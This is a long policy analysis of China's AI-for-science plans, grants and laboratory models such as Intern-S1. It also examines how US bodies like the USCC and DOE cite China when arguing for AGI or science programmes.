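# China's state AI-for-science programmes and how Western debates invoke them

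## What China's plans and funding calls commit the state to

AI for science, which Chinese writers often shorten to AI4S, is the use of artificial intelligence to do scientific research. It ranges from models that predict a protein's shape from its sequence to systems that propose an experiment, run it on automated equipment and interpret the result. *China launches special deployment of 'AI for Science'* (Yang, 2023) reports a looser official definition, a "deep integration" of machine learning and scientific research. *Novel paradigm of AI-driven scientific research* (Wang and Miao, 2023), published that spring in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, treats AI for science as a new way of doing science that had become urgent with ChatGPT.

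Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. A government that funds AGI is aiming for general ability first, with science as one of many later uses. If it funds AI for science instead, it can judge its spending by the drugs, materials or measurements that result, and it may need only a model that does one job well.

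The two aims overlap where laboratories use general models for research, and Chinese researchers disagree about how much this approach can achieve. E Weinan, who chairs the academic committee of the AI for Science Institute in Beijing, told a congress there in August 2026 that patching scientific skills onto general-purpose models cannot solve hard problems in basic science. *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research* (Chen, 2026) reports his argument but no test of it, and his institute builds the specialised infrastructure he recommends. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has taken the opposite approach. In March 2026 it launched a plan under the name "AGI for Science", or AGI4S, and *上海AI实验室发布“AGI4S珠穆朗玛计划”* (Li and Xu) describes a base model that combines general and specialised ability.

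The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national plans. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) coordinates programmes, and the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the main state funder of basic research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs more than half of the country's large scientific facilities. City governments, especially those of Beijing and Shanghai, also write their own plans and give their own grants.

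Advocates of large public AI projects in the United States and the European Union cite China as a reason to act, so they watch these bodies. Some want projects for science, like the US government's Genesis Mission or the EU's virtual institute RAISE. Others want a public project to build AGI. A Chinese grant for protein design supports the first group's case more than the second's, so both the wording and the funding amounts in the Chinese documents matter.

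### From the 2017 plan to the 2023 deployment

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017 (English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan calls for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020 and to lead in some technologies and applications by 2025. By 2030, China should lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications and be the main global centre of AI innovation.

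The figures attached to those steps concern industry. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, with related industries at 1, 5 and 10 trillion. Its 2030 goals call for using AI in production, daily life, public administration and defence, but do not mention scientific research. The State Council also described AI as a new focus of international competition and acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

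On 27 March 2023, the state news agency Xinhua reported that MOST and NSFC had begun a "special deployment" of AI for science. *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled* (Li, 2023) presents it as a follow-up to the 2017 plan. The deployment covers four basic disciplines (mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy) and four applied fields (drug discovery, gene research, crop and animal breeding, and new materials). MOST pledged to promote new models and algorithms for major scientific problems and to develop specialised platforms for typical research fields. It also pledged to speed up work on a national platform for public computing power and to encourage research bodies to open their data, with access graded by type.

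Neither Li nor Yang gives a budget. There may not have been one, because Yang says a planning office at the ministry was to pull together projects, platforms and people, which sounds more like coordinating existing resources than creating a new fund. On this evidence, the 2023 deployment established a priority, but it can't be used to estimate Chinese spending.

The next day, *China aims to move ahead in AI race* (2023), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, presented the deployment as part of a race. The ministry's own list of tasks, however, included an international academic platform for work on shared problems such as cancer and the climate crisis.

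### What the science foundation's grants are worth

Four days later, a guide for applicants to NSFC's research programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI methods gave actual sums. Two of the programme's three core problems concern AI itself: why deep learning works, and how to build methods that need less labelled data. The third is the use of new methods in science. NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023) therefore covers the theory of neural networks as well as solvers for the Schrödinger equation and a platform for designing large biological molecules. Applicants for that platform had to promise to make at least three new medical proteins in the laboratory and to cut the time of traditional experiments by at least half.

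NSFC's later *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) added a tier of larger grants. Its guide for the following year, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), removed the small exploratory grants. The totals below are the planned number of grants multiplied by their size.

| Guide | Planned grants | Direct costs per grant (yuan) | Total (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
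| 2023 | 25–30 exploratory; 6–8 key | about 0.8 million; about 3 million | 38–48 million |
| 2025 | about 15 exploratory; 6 key; 3 integration | about 0.4 million; about 3 million; 8–12 million | 48–60 million |
| 2026 | about 5 key; 4 integration | about 2 million; 3–5 million | 22–30 million |

The highest of these totals, 60 million yuan, was worth about 8.3 million US dollars at the translators' rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar, and the larger grants were to run for four years. The 2026 round is about half the size of the previous one. NSFC runs many other programmes, and these figures leave out indirect costs, so they don't measure China's total spending on AI for science. They do indicate the scale of a programme whose stated purpose is to support a leading Chinese position in international competition in science and technology.

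The money also looks small beside the targets. For one of the 2026 integration grants, worth at most 5 million yuan, NSFC wants a model with at least 10 billion parameters for aerospace engineering and at least three prototype engines of different thrust, which the grant alone could not pay for. For another, it wants a pathology model with 30 billion parameters, trained on data from 500,000 patients and checked in 100 medical institutions. NSFC requires applicants to have a good base of earlier work, and it most likely tops up projects that other funders largely pay for.

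Much of the science is specific. The 2025 topics include virtual cells and the diagnosis of rare diseases, and the 2026 topics include a database of at least 100,000 designs for stellarators, a type of fusion reactor. But the 2025 guide also has a grant for a "general purpose" language model with a new architecture that separates memory from reasoning, to be tested at 7 billion parameters or more. The Chinese word for "general" in these guides, 通用 (*tongyong*), also appears in a phrase that can be translated as either "general purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence", according to a translator's note to the 2023 guide. An English reader who sees only the second translation may think the text describes an AGI programme when the Chinese supports something much more ordinary.

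### The 2026 call of the AI Major Project

The most detailed commitments come from a larger programme, the National Science and Technology Major Project on New-Generation Artificial Intelligence, or AI Major Project. It opened a first round of public applications in June 2026. The Office of the National Science and Technology Major Program on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence set out six tasks in its guide for applicants, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*. All six are about science, and each runs for two years.

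| Task | Maximum projects | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Science agents in nine fields | 18 | 95% task success; research efficiency up 200%; 30,000 users; five breakthroughs |
| Data tools and datasets, one project in each of ten disciplines | 10 | at least ten tools and one high-quality dataset per project |
| Data production lines at major research facilities | 10 | normally one petabyte of data a year per project |
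| Storage for combined supercomputing and AI | 1 | a top-20 score in the IO500 ranking of storage systems |
| Programming framework for Chinese hardware | 1 | at least three types of Chinese hardware; under 5% of core code changed in a move between them |
| Detection and repair of scientific hallucinations | 3 | at least 90% of false citations found |
| Total | 43 | |

In the first task, a science agent is an AI system with specialist tools and knowledge that can form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. The nine fields are chemistry, high-energy physics, breeding, disease diagnosis, new drugs, biological structure, materials, earth science and quantum technology. Each agent must plug into a shared "cross-disciplinary scientific discovery system" that can schedule it and coordinate it with the others. The remaining tasks supply what such a system needs: clean data, storage,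 software that runs on Chinese chips, and a check on hallucinations, which are invented facts, references or causal claims. The office will fund three teams in parallel for the hallucination task, an arrangement Chinese funders call a horse race.

The agents' targets are exact numbers, but their terms are loosely defined. An efficiency gain of 200% means three times the output of traditional research for the same effort, but the guide gives no baseline or unit of output, and it does not define a breakthrough. It is also unclear whether the 30,000 users and five breakthroughs apply to each project or to all of them together, since the office wrote "per project" for the data tasks but not for the agents. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), a notice to its own researchers, says that a project should cover every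 indicator listed. If that holds for the agents, 18 projects would have to produce 90 breakthroughs and reach 540,000 users within two years. That seems a lot to ask, though a reviewer who interpreted "breakthrough" generously could make that target easy to meet.

The guide gives no amounts in yuan but requires matching money of at least four times the central grant. The central grant can therefore cover at most one fifth of a project's cost. For a project of 100 million yuan, that is at most 20 million, and partners have to find the other 80 million. In one 2025 call for software that runs scientific calculations on Chinese graphics chips, the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality offered a single grant of up to 2 million yuan and asked companies to add at least twice what they requested (*关于发布 2025 年度关键技术研发计划“新一代信息技术”项目申报指南的通知*, 2025). A company that took the full grant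 would run a project of at least 6 million yuan and pay at least two thirds of it, compared with the minimum of four fifths that partners must pay under the national rule.

The rule limits only the central government's share of a project, so Chinese totals are easy to misread in both directions. Treating the full cost of these projects as central spending overstates that spending at least fivefold. But counting only central grants may understate public spending, because the office encourages local governments, as well as the market, to contribute matching money.

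According to NYU Shanghai, a project can have up to five sub-projects and ten institutions, and foreign scientists may lead one if a mainland institution employs them. These rules are more open than talk of a race suggests, although the office also wants all results to favour Chinese hardware and software, as well as open source.

The most important passage for Western debates is the general aim at the front of the guide. The office wants Chinese AI theory, technology and applications to reach a world-leading level overall, and China to become a main world centre of AI innovation. This repeats the 2030 goal of the 2017 plan almost word for word. The aim covers uses in the economy, society and defence as well as science, so the AI Major Project is a general AI programme, although its first round, for 2026, is entirely about science. Advocates can fairly cite the round in support of a science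 project, or the aim in support of a broad national AI effort. The guide gives much weaker support to the claim that China has a state AGI project. The aim does not mention AGI, and the letters appear only once in the guide, inside "AGI4S", as a setting for testing storage software.

Other Chinese funders do write about general AI. In *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南*, Jiangsu province lists among its goals the key technologies of 通用人工智能, the phrase with two English translations, and specifies abilities to perceive, understand and decide. The work it then describes covers AI agents, robots and models for particular industries. Jiangsu has an industrial base to modernise, and may mean little more by the phrase than versatile AI.

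### National policy, the cities and the Academy

Two national policies sit above the funding calls. The State Council (2025) published its "AI Plus" opinions on 26 August 2025 to spread AI through six areas, with science and technology listed first. It wants to speed up scientific discovery through large scientific models, upgraded research facilities and open, shared datasets. The policy sets no numerical target for science, only for smart devices and AI agents, which should reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

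China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a brief for members of the US Congress, describes it as a high-level document that sets priorities and informs other policies. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights its promise of "extraordinary measures" for AI, quantum technology and other fields. AI News's *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026) reports that the plan places AI alongside quantum computing, biotechnology and energy in its science policy, and calls for better AI chips, new model architectures and core algorithms. These last three goals concern research into AI rather than the use of AI for research. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that this is the first such plan since the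 United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. The restriction probably explains why one of a science programme's six tasks is to move code between Chinese processors.

Cities turn national policy into local projects. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展 2026 年度上海市“人工智能+”及科学智能“百团百项”项目申报工作的通知* (2026) cites the AI Plus opinions as the reason for inviting young scientists from China and abroad to apply AI to problems that industry needs solved, and to found companies on the results. Beijing's three-year plan has 18 tasks and centres on autonomous laboratories, where AI plans experiments, machines carry them out and the results feed the next round. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026) names six priority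 fields: high-energy physics, materials, medicine, life sciences, quantum technology and breeding. All six have counterparts among the nine fields of the national call. A Beijing laboratory that wins a central grant may therefore be able to get matching money from the city, though the city's summary promises "diversified funding policies" without giving a sum.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences announced its own programme on 29 September 2026. Its first ten projects, as Xinhua reported in *CAS launches program for breakthroughs at science frontiers* (2026), include the synthesis of new elements, the nature of dark matter and dark energy, and the creation of synthetic cells. AI is meant to search the literature and experimental data for problems close to a solution, which automated experiments at the Academy's facilities would then test quickly. The Academy operates 43 of China's 77 major research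 facilities, so it has the equipment to attempt this. This is the Chinese programme furthest from an AGI project, because its questions come from physics and biology and AI is used to choose among them. Xinhua's report does not include a budget either.

Plans and calls of this kind are good evidence of what Chinese officials want, which targets applicants must accept and on what terms the state will pay. They reveal little about how much money has been spent, because 43 is the maximum number of projects and "about 15" is the number of grants NSFC intended to make. Only award lists and accounts could show the actual amounts. There can be no evidence of results from the science agents yet, because applications closed on 16 July 2026 and the projects run for two years. The five breakthroughs could be counted in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

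## What Chinese laboratories and publication counts show

State-backed Chinese laboratories have already released scientific AI models, and researchers have counted Chinese papers for years. Both are evidence of output, unlike the plans and funding calls, but it is much harder to tell how much of that output China would have produced without the programmes.

### How the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its models

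The Shanghai AI Laboratory makes the Intern-S family of scientific foundation models, which are large AI models trained on scientific data for many research tasks. Bowen Zhou, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, leads the team, according to the university's *Intern-S Series* (2025). *Intern-S1* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the first model, lists more than 170 contributors, which gives a rough idea of the project's size. It gives no budget and names no funder, so it does not show how much public money went into the project.

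The laboratory built Intern-S1, released in July 2025, by attaching its own 6-billion-parameter network for reading images to Qwen3-235B, an open model from the private company Alibaba. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.) These two parts account for nearly all of Intern-S1's 241 billion parameters. Like Qwen3, Intern-S1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of input to only a few of them. The model uses only about 28 billion parameters for any one piece, so it needs much less computation to run than its full size suggests.

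The team also changed how the model reads scientific data. The letter C can be part of a DNA sequence, a molecular formula or a multiple-choice question, and an ordinary language model starts from the same internal representation in all three cases. Intern-S1 detects molecular and protein strings and gives them separate representations. Another component compresses long series of measurements, such as seismic waves or brain recordings, into a form the language model can use.

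The team then trained the model on 5 trillion more tokens, or short pieces of text, more than half of them from scientific sources. Web crawls contain little science, so the team used small classifiers to find it, raising the share of relevant text in six scientific fields from about 2% to 50%. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted more than 1,000 kinds of task and training strengthened the behaviour that scored well. Fixed rules or a checking model marked answers that could be right or wrong, a separate model scored open-ended writing, and the system combined the scores into one reward.

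Bai and colleagues compared Intern-S1 with its starting model and with three leading closed models of mid-2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-4.

| Test | Qwen3-235B | Intern-S1 | Best of the three closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolInstruct (small molecules) | 28.7 | 51.0 | 47.3 |
| ChemBench (chemistry questions) | 75.8 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| MatBench (properties of materials) | 52.1 | 75.0 | 67.9 |
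| ProteinLMBench (proteins) | 59.8 | 63.1 | 67.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 71.1 | 77.3 | 87.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 81.5 | 86.0 | 91.7 |

The gap between the first two columns best measures what the laboratory added. It is more than 22 points for small molecules and materials, but only about 5 or 6 points on the last two tests, which the team classes as general reasoning. Intern-S1 also beat the closed models on four of five science tests that use images. So in mid-2025 a state-backed laboratory could turn a good open model into a leader in several specialised fields, though the resulting model still trailed the best American models in general reasoning.

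### A larger model, then a much smaller one

In February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a model with one trillion parameters. The team quadrupled the number of experts, starting the new ones as copies of experts that Intern-S1 used heavily (Intern-S1-Pro Team, *Intern-S1-Pro*, 2026). The copies diverged during training. The model has 512 experts and uses eight at a time, or about 22 billion parameters, according to Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The team sorted the experts into eight groups and made the router choose one from each, which spreads the work evenly across processors.

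Intern-S1-Pro beat both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on six of nine science tests but trailed the better of the two on most general tests. It scored 55.5 on SciReasoner, a set of 149 scientific tasks, against 14.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 52.5 on Biology-Instruction, a test of reading DNA, RNA and protein sequences, against 12.0. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on questions about microscope images, by 69.0 to 63.3. The laboratory had trained Intern-S1-Pro on the dataset behind Biology-Instruction, and a general model without that training would naturally do badly there. The large gaps are therefore better evidence of what specialised training can do than of a Chinese lead in scientific reasoning.

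The same report includes a comparison relevant to the laboratory's dispute with E Weinan, who argues that scientific skills patched onto general models cannot solve hard problems. The Intern-S1-Pro Team tested its general model against a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. The general model averaged 52.5 to the specialist's 39.2 and scored higher on 17 of 21 tasks, though it did much worse at sorting RNA into families (34.5 to 63.1). This counts against the view that specialist models are always better at narrow tasks, but it does not settle the dispute. Intern-S1-Pro was also larger and was trained on an improved version of the data, and predicting a known property is easier than solving an open problem.

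The team wrote that greater size was "imperative" for a model that has to cover so many sciences. Three months later, on 15 May 2026, the laboratory released the first Intern-S2-Preview model, according to BestHub's *Open‑Source 35B Intern‑S2‑Preview Rivals Trillion‑Parameter Models on Scientific Benchmarks*, and a paper on it followed in August. The model's performance gives a reason to doubt the claim about size. With 35 billion parameters, it performs about as well as Intern-S1-Pro on several core scientific tasks, according to InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, the laboratory's own description. The team achieved this by training on more varied and more difficult scientific tasks. It again started from an Alibaba model, this time Qwen3.5, as vLLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* notes.

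The newest of the three models nearly matched its predecessor on those tasks with less than 4% of the parameters, and at least two of the three depended on an open model released by a company. This is relevant to Western advocates of very large public projects, because a government that wanted to copy the results might need good scientific data and a strong open model more than it needed a trillion parameters.

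### Science as a step towards AGI

Bai and colleagues present Intern-S1 as a step towards AGI, a term they do not define. They observe that successive open models improved quickly on popular tests of mathematics and general knowledge but hardly at all on three tests of chemistry and materials. In their view, a truly general intelligence would have to do well at both, so a scalable way to teach a model subjects with little data would be progress towards AGI as well as useful to chemists. They also call scientific research one of AGI's ultimate goals.

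This makes the laboratory an awkward example for either side of the Western debate. Advocates of a public AGI project can cite it as a state-backed Chinese laboratory that openly pursues AGI, but Intern-S1 was distinctive mostly for its training on scientific data and tasks. That training is useful evidence for advocates of a public science project, although the people who did it saw it as part of a route to AGI. The laboratory's ambitions do not seem to have narrowed since then, as its page *Intern Large Models* lists a paper entitled "Atria Dawn: The Dawn of Agentic Superintelligence".

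Still, researchers' ambitions are not government policy. Technical reports often open with a grand purpose, and these researchers may have meant theirs sincerely without any ministry having asked for AGI. The claim that the Chinese state has an AGI project needs a state document that shows it, and the 2026 call is not such a document.

### Results from experiments

A discovery has to be tested against nature, unlike the answer to a benchmark question, which is already known. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's clearest candidates for discoveries come from GeneScientist, a crop-breeding system it launched with the Yazhouwan National Laboratory in Hainan and China Agricultural University. Xinhua's *As AI moves deeper into scientific research, experts weigh its promise, limits* (2026) reports that the system has identified and validated dozens of previously unknown gene functions in crops such as rice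 and maize.

If "validated" means tested in experiments on plants, as it usually does in this field, the result is better evidence of scientific value than any of the scores above. But Xinhua names nobody outside the partnership who confirmed the functions. It also does not say whether any of the genes matter to breeders or how many of the system's proposals failed. Dozens of successes would be much less impressive out of ten thousand proposals than out of a hundred.

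The same article describes a team at Peking University that linked 11 robotic workstations into a production line for perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon. An AI model proposes a recipe, robots make the cells, and the measurements feed into the next proposal. The team has made 50,000 devices this way, so the automation clearly works. But Xinhua gives no figures for the cells' efficiency or lifetime, so readers can't tell whether the system has found better ones.

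The Chinese Academy of Sciences has its own system, ScienceOne 100, which combines a general scientific model with eight models for particular disciplines. Its most popular function is a literature assistant. *Novel AI model to advance research and redefine innovation landscape* (Li, 2026) reports the Academy's claim that the assistant is 90% accurate, against about 70% for mainstream international systems, but names neither the test nor the rival systems. If the figure holds up, the assistant would save researchers time, though that is not yet a scientific discovery.

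### Papers about AI and papers that use it

Publication counts cover the whole country, so advocates can use them to make broader claims than evidence from a few laboratories would support. But "AI papers" can mean research into AI itself, research in another science that uses AI, or both.

China leads by a wide margin in publications on AI in general. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) counts papers that OpenAlex, an open database of research, classifies under AI or machine learning, and credits each country in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. China's share rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the EU fell from over 57% to under 25%. The 2025 figures are provisional.

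Publication totals depend heavily on how AI research is defined. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) counts 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* reports that a white paper by two Shanghai institutions and Nature Research Intelligence counts 273,900 from China alone that year, more than four times Digital Science's world total. Both counts put China first, so the ranking is much safer to quote than either total.

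European Commission researchers have tried to measure the use of AI in science. *Trends in the use of AI in science* (Arranz, Bianchini and colleagues, 2023) ranked China first, the EU second and the United States third. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence in Science* (Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues, 2025), covers about 3 million papers from 80 fields between 2000 and 2022. China's output of AI papers rose sharply after 2016 and passed that of both the EU and the United States. The working paper charts these trends but does not give national percentages.

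These papers may not all use AI as a tool. Bianchini and colleagues relied on the same OpenAlex categories as Hung, so a paper that proposes a new algorithm for detecting cancer and one that applies an old algorithm to new patients can both count. Their 80 fields include project management and remotely operated vehicles as well as genetics and drug targets. They chose fields with many papers or heavy use of AI, and warn that the trends do not represent all of science.

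The Commission's Joint Research Centre used a different definition and found the United States and China nearly tied. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Purificato, Bili and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a commercial database, for papers that combine AI terms with phrases about how research works, such as "hypothesis generation" or "experimental design". They found 77,306 papers from January 2015 to May 2025, of which the United States had 15,437 (20%), China 15,209 (19.7%) and the EU 12,167 (15.7%). This search was also not very precise, since "discovery" next to "machine learning" was enough to include a paper.

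In 2022 China produced 27% of the world's scientific publications, the EU 18.1% and the United States 13.1%, according to the European Commission (2024). China's lead in AI papers is therefore partly a lead in papers of every kind. On the Joint Research Centre's definition, China's share of AI papers is smaller than its share of all scientific papers, while the American share is larger. The periods differ and Scopus covers Asian countries incompletely, so I would not put much weight on the exact gap, but I see little sign in these figures that China has specialised in AI for science more than its rivals have.

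### Impact, novelty and the range of topics

Bianchini and colleagues also looked at citations, because publication counts don't measure quality. Since 2020, China has had the largest number of AI papers among the 1% most cited papers. Across all countries, AI papers had about 40% higher odds of reaching that top 1% than other papers, after adjustment for field, year, number of authors and a few other features. The researchers measured novelty by checking whether a paper introduced words, phrases or combinations of them that later papers reused. AI papers also scored higher on novelty, and their advantage in both novelty and citations was greatest in China.

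These measures are indirect. The name of a new software tool counts as a new word if another paper repeats it, and a large national research community has more people to repeat its members' terms and cite their papers. Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that China's advantage might reflect sheer volume and that inventive teams may simply be quicker to adopt AI. They also credit Chinese government investment with the country's lead. That may be right, but they did not test it, because their statistical models contain no measure of investment.

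Hao and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, found that AI tools raise scientists' impact but narrow the range of topics studied. This is compatible with the Commission's results, because papers can each contain a new phrase and still address the same few questions. Purificato and colleagues similarly warn that AI may reinforce established lines of research. A state programme that judged itself by citations could therefore report success while Chinese science as a whole became less varied, since neither paper counts nor citation counts would measure that change.

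### Whether state programmes caused the growth

The Commission's data on novelty and citations end in 2022, so they cannot show any effect of the deployment that China's science ministry announced in March 2023. China was already ahead by then in AI papers with at least ten citations. Its lead began in about 2018, shortly after the State Council's 2017 plan, but the growth of Chinese science in general and the worldwide spread of deep learning could also explain the timing. Hung's count and the Joint Research Centre's run past 2023, but they compare countries rather than researchers with and without state support.

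Incentives can also raise output without improving its quality. Chinese applicants filed 76% of the world's AI patents between 2009 and 2024, and Purificato and colleagues link this to policies that reward filing whether or not the inventions get better. Rewards for publishing could inflate paper counts in the same way.

The Intern-S models are more direct evidence, because a state-backed institution made them. But the published reports don't show whether the laboratory would have built them without the 2023 initiative, or whether Alibaba or another company would have done so instead. Bianchini and colleagues call for studies that isolate the effects of AI grants and of access to computing. In China, such a study could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and track both groups' experiments as well as their papers.

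## How US advocates cite China for AGI and for science

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, cited competition with China when it called for a national AGI programme. The Department of Energy and its supporters in Congress also cite this competition when they argue for AI in science.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the USCC in 2000 to monitor trade with China and what it means for US national security. It usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes a report with recommendations, as commissioner Mike Kuiken explains in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*.

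The USCC's first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its November 2024 report, was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This would mostly be a purchasing programme. Congress would authorise and fund multi-year contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that puts government orders ahead of other customers'. The commission did not specify a budget, deadline or lead agency.

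It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress could not tell from this definition when the programme had succeeded, because a system as good as a typical chemist, lawyer and programmer might meet the first part, while the second requires a system better than every living expert.

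The commission judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and that each country had some advantages in data. It found that China was developing AI for economic growth and for military uses such as drones and decision-making, and had "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to build advanced models. It did not mention a Chinese AGI programme in any of the chapter's key findings. The chapter does describe a Chinese counterpart to the Manhattan Project, Project 596, which produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964.

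Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, went further, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this claim against the commission's 793-page report on the day it was published and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely also noticed basic mistakes in the report, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union had four at the time, while the United States had dozens.

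Lovely did not claim to have proved that China wasn't racing. A secret programme would leave little trace in public documents, and Chinese leaders may have changed their minds since publishing the 2017 plan, which Lovely cites as evidence of ordinary industrial ambition. But the commission has the burden of proof because it wants Congress to fund a race, and it offered no evidence on this point that readers could check.

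Kuiken and the commission's vice-chair, Randall Schriver, defended the recommendation in a February 2025 interview with Axios, but they also offered no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. Kuiken said everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and the United States should get there first. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence services for a warning. When Axios asked about humans losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government.

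This argument from caution doesn't depend on Helberg's claim. If AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, even a modest chance of a Chinese lead might justify acting early. But acting early also carries risks. An openly declared American race could persuade China to start one, and Kuiken's preference for American ownership doesn't address the worry that nobody could control the system.

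Axios also mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had surprised many Americans the month before. DeepSeek's success showed how capable Chinese developers were, but it was not evidence of a state AGI project, because DeepSeek is private.

### The commission turns to quantum computing and data

A year later, the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) set a different national goal. It asked Congress to aim for "Quantum First" by 2030, meaning an American lead in quantum computing for cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) treated this as the report's main technology proposal. The commission was more open about its reasoning this time, although a presumption is weak evidence. It wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing"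 to build quantum computers that can break codes, and that China is probably hiding its most advanced work.

The commission's 2025 recommendations on AI concentrated on restricting China. It wanted exporters to fit advanced chips with tracking technology, and Chinese customers to rent the most powerful permitted chips through the cloud instead of buying them. Neither measure would develop AGI in the United States, although one other recommendation, on advanced technology, is classified.

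The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a March working paper, repeats the commission's 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key concepts, but it argues about factories rather than AGI. It says that as Chinese manufacturers adopt open AI models, they generate industrial data that could give China an advantage even if the United States keeps the best chips from it. By August 2026 Kuiken, now vice-chair, was calling a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of a Reuters story. He had just led the commission's first visit to China in seven years and complained that he could not get many of the meetings he wanted.

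The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on how China uses data and another on its effort to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. The report makes 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists independent security reviews for Chinese open models in sensitive American uses, new conditions on chip exports and an "American data initiative", but no AGI programme. The commission seems to have let its 2024 proposal lapse without formally retracting it, so anyone who cites the USCC today for an AGI project is relying on a two-year-old recommendation.

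Washington does keep repeating a much broader Chinese goal, set in 2017, to lead the world in AI by 2030. Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that it comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI.

### A chart of research papers in the Senate

The Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. In May 2024, six months before the USCC's report, the department announced its Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) initiative. Deputy secretary David Turk described the aim as a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", as Axios reported in *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). In July the department set out its plans in *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A bill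 in Congress would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to Utility Dive.

Senator Joe Manchin, one of the bill's two sponsors, compared US research with China's at a hearing on 12 September 2024. The transcript, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), describes his chart as a ranking of countries by their share of "quality research papers". China had 37% of these papers in artificial intelligence and the United States had 13%. The United States led in quantum computing, by 34% to 15%, and narrowly in high-performance computing. Manchin said he used papers because the US government does not trust China's figures for its spending.

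That is a sensible reason to look for another measure, but the chart could not support Manchin's conclusion. He told the committee that China had "37 percent more capabilities", when 37% was its share of a set of papers. He also named no source for the figures when he introduced the chart. The more serious problem is that the chart counted research into AI, while the bill was largely about using AI in other sciences. When the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to count papers that used AI in other sciences, it found the two countries almost level.

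Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures, a witness at the hearing, gave more specific evidence. He read out a passage that names the Argonne, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories as models for new Chinese ones, and attributed it to China's Five-Year Plan for 2016 to 2020. If Chinese planners admire these laboratories, Congress has a good reason to value them, but the passage is not evidence about AI for science, which became a named Chinese programme only in 2023. Kaushik also told the senators that China aims to "dominate" AI by 2030, which is stronger than the 2017 plan's stated aim of reaching a world-leading level.

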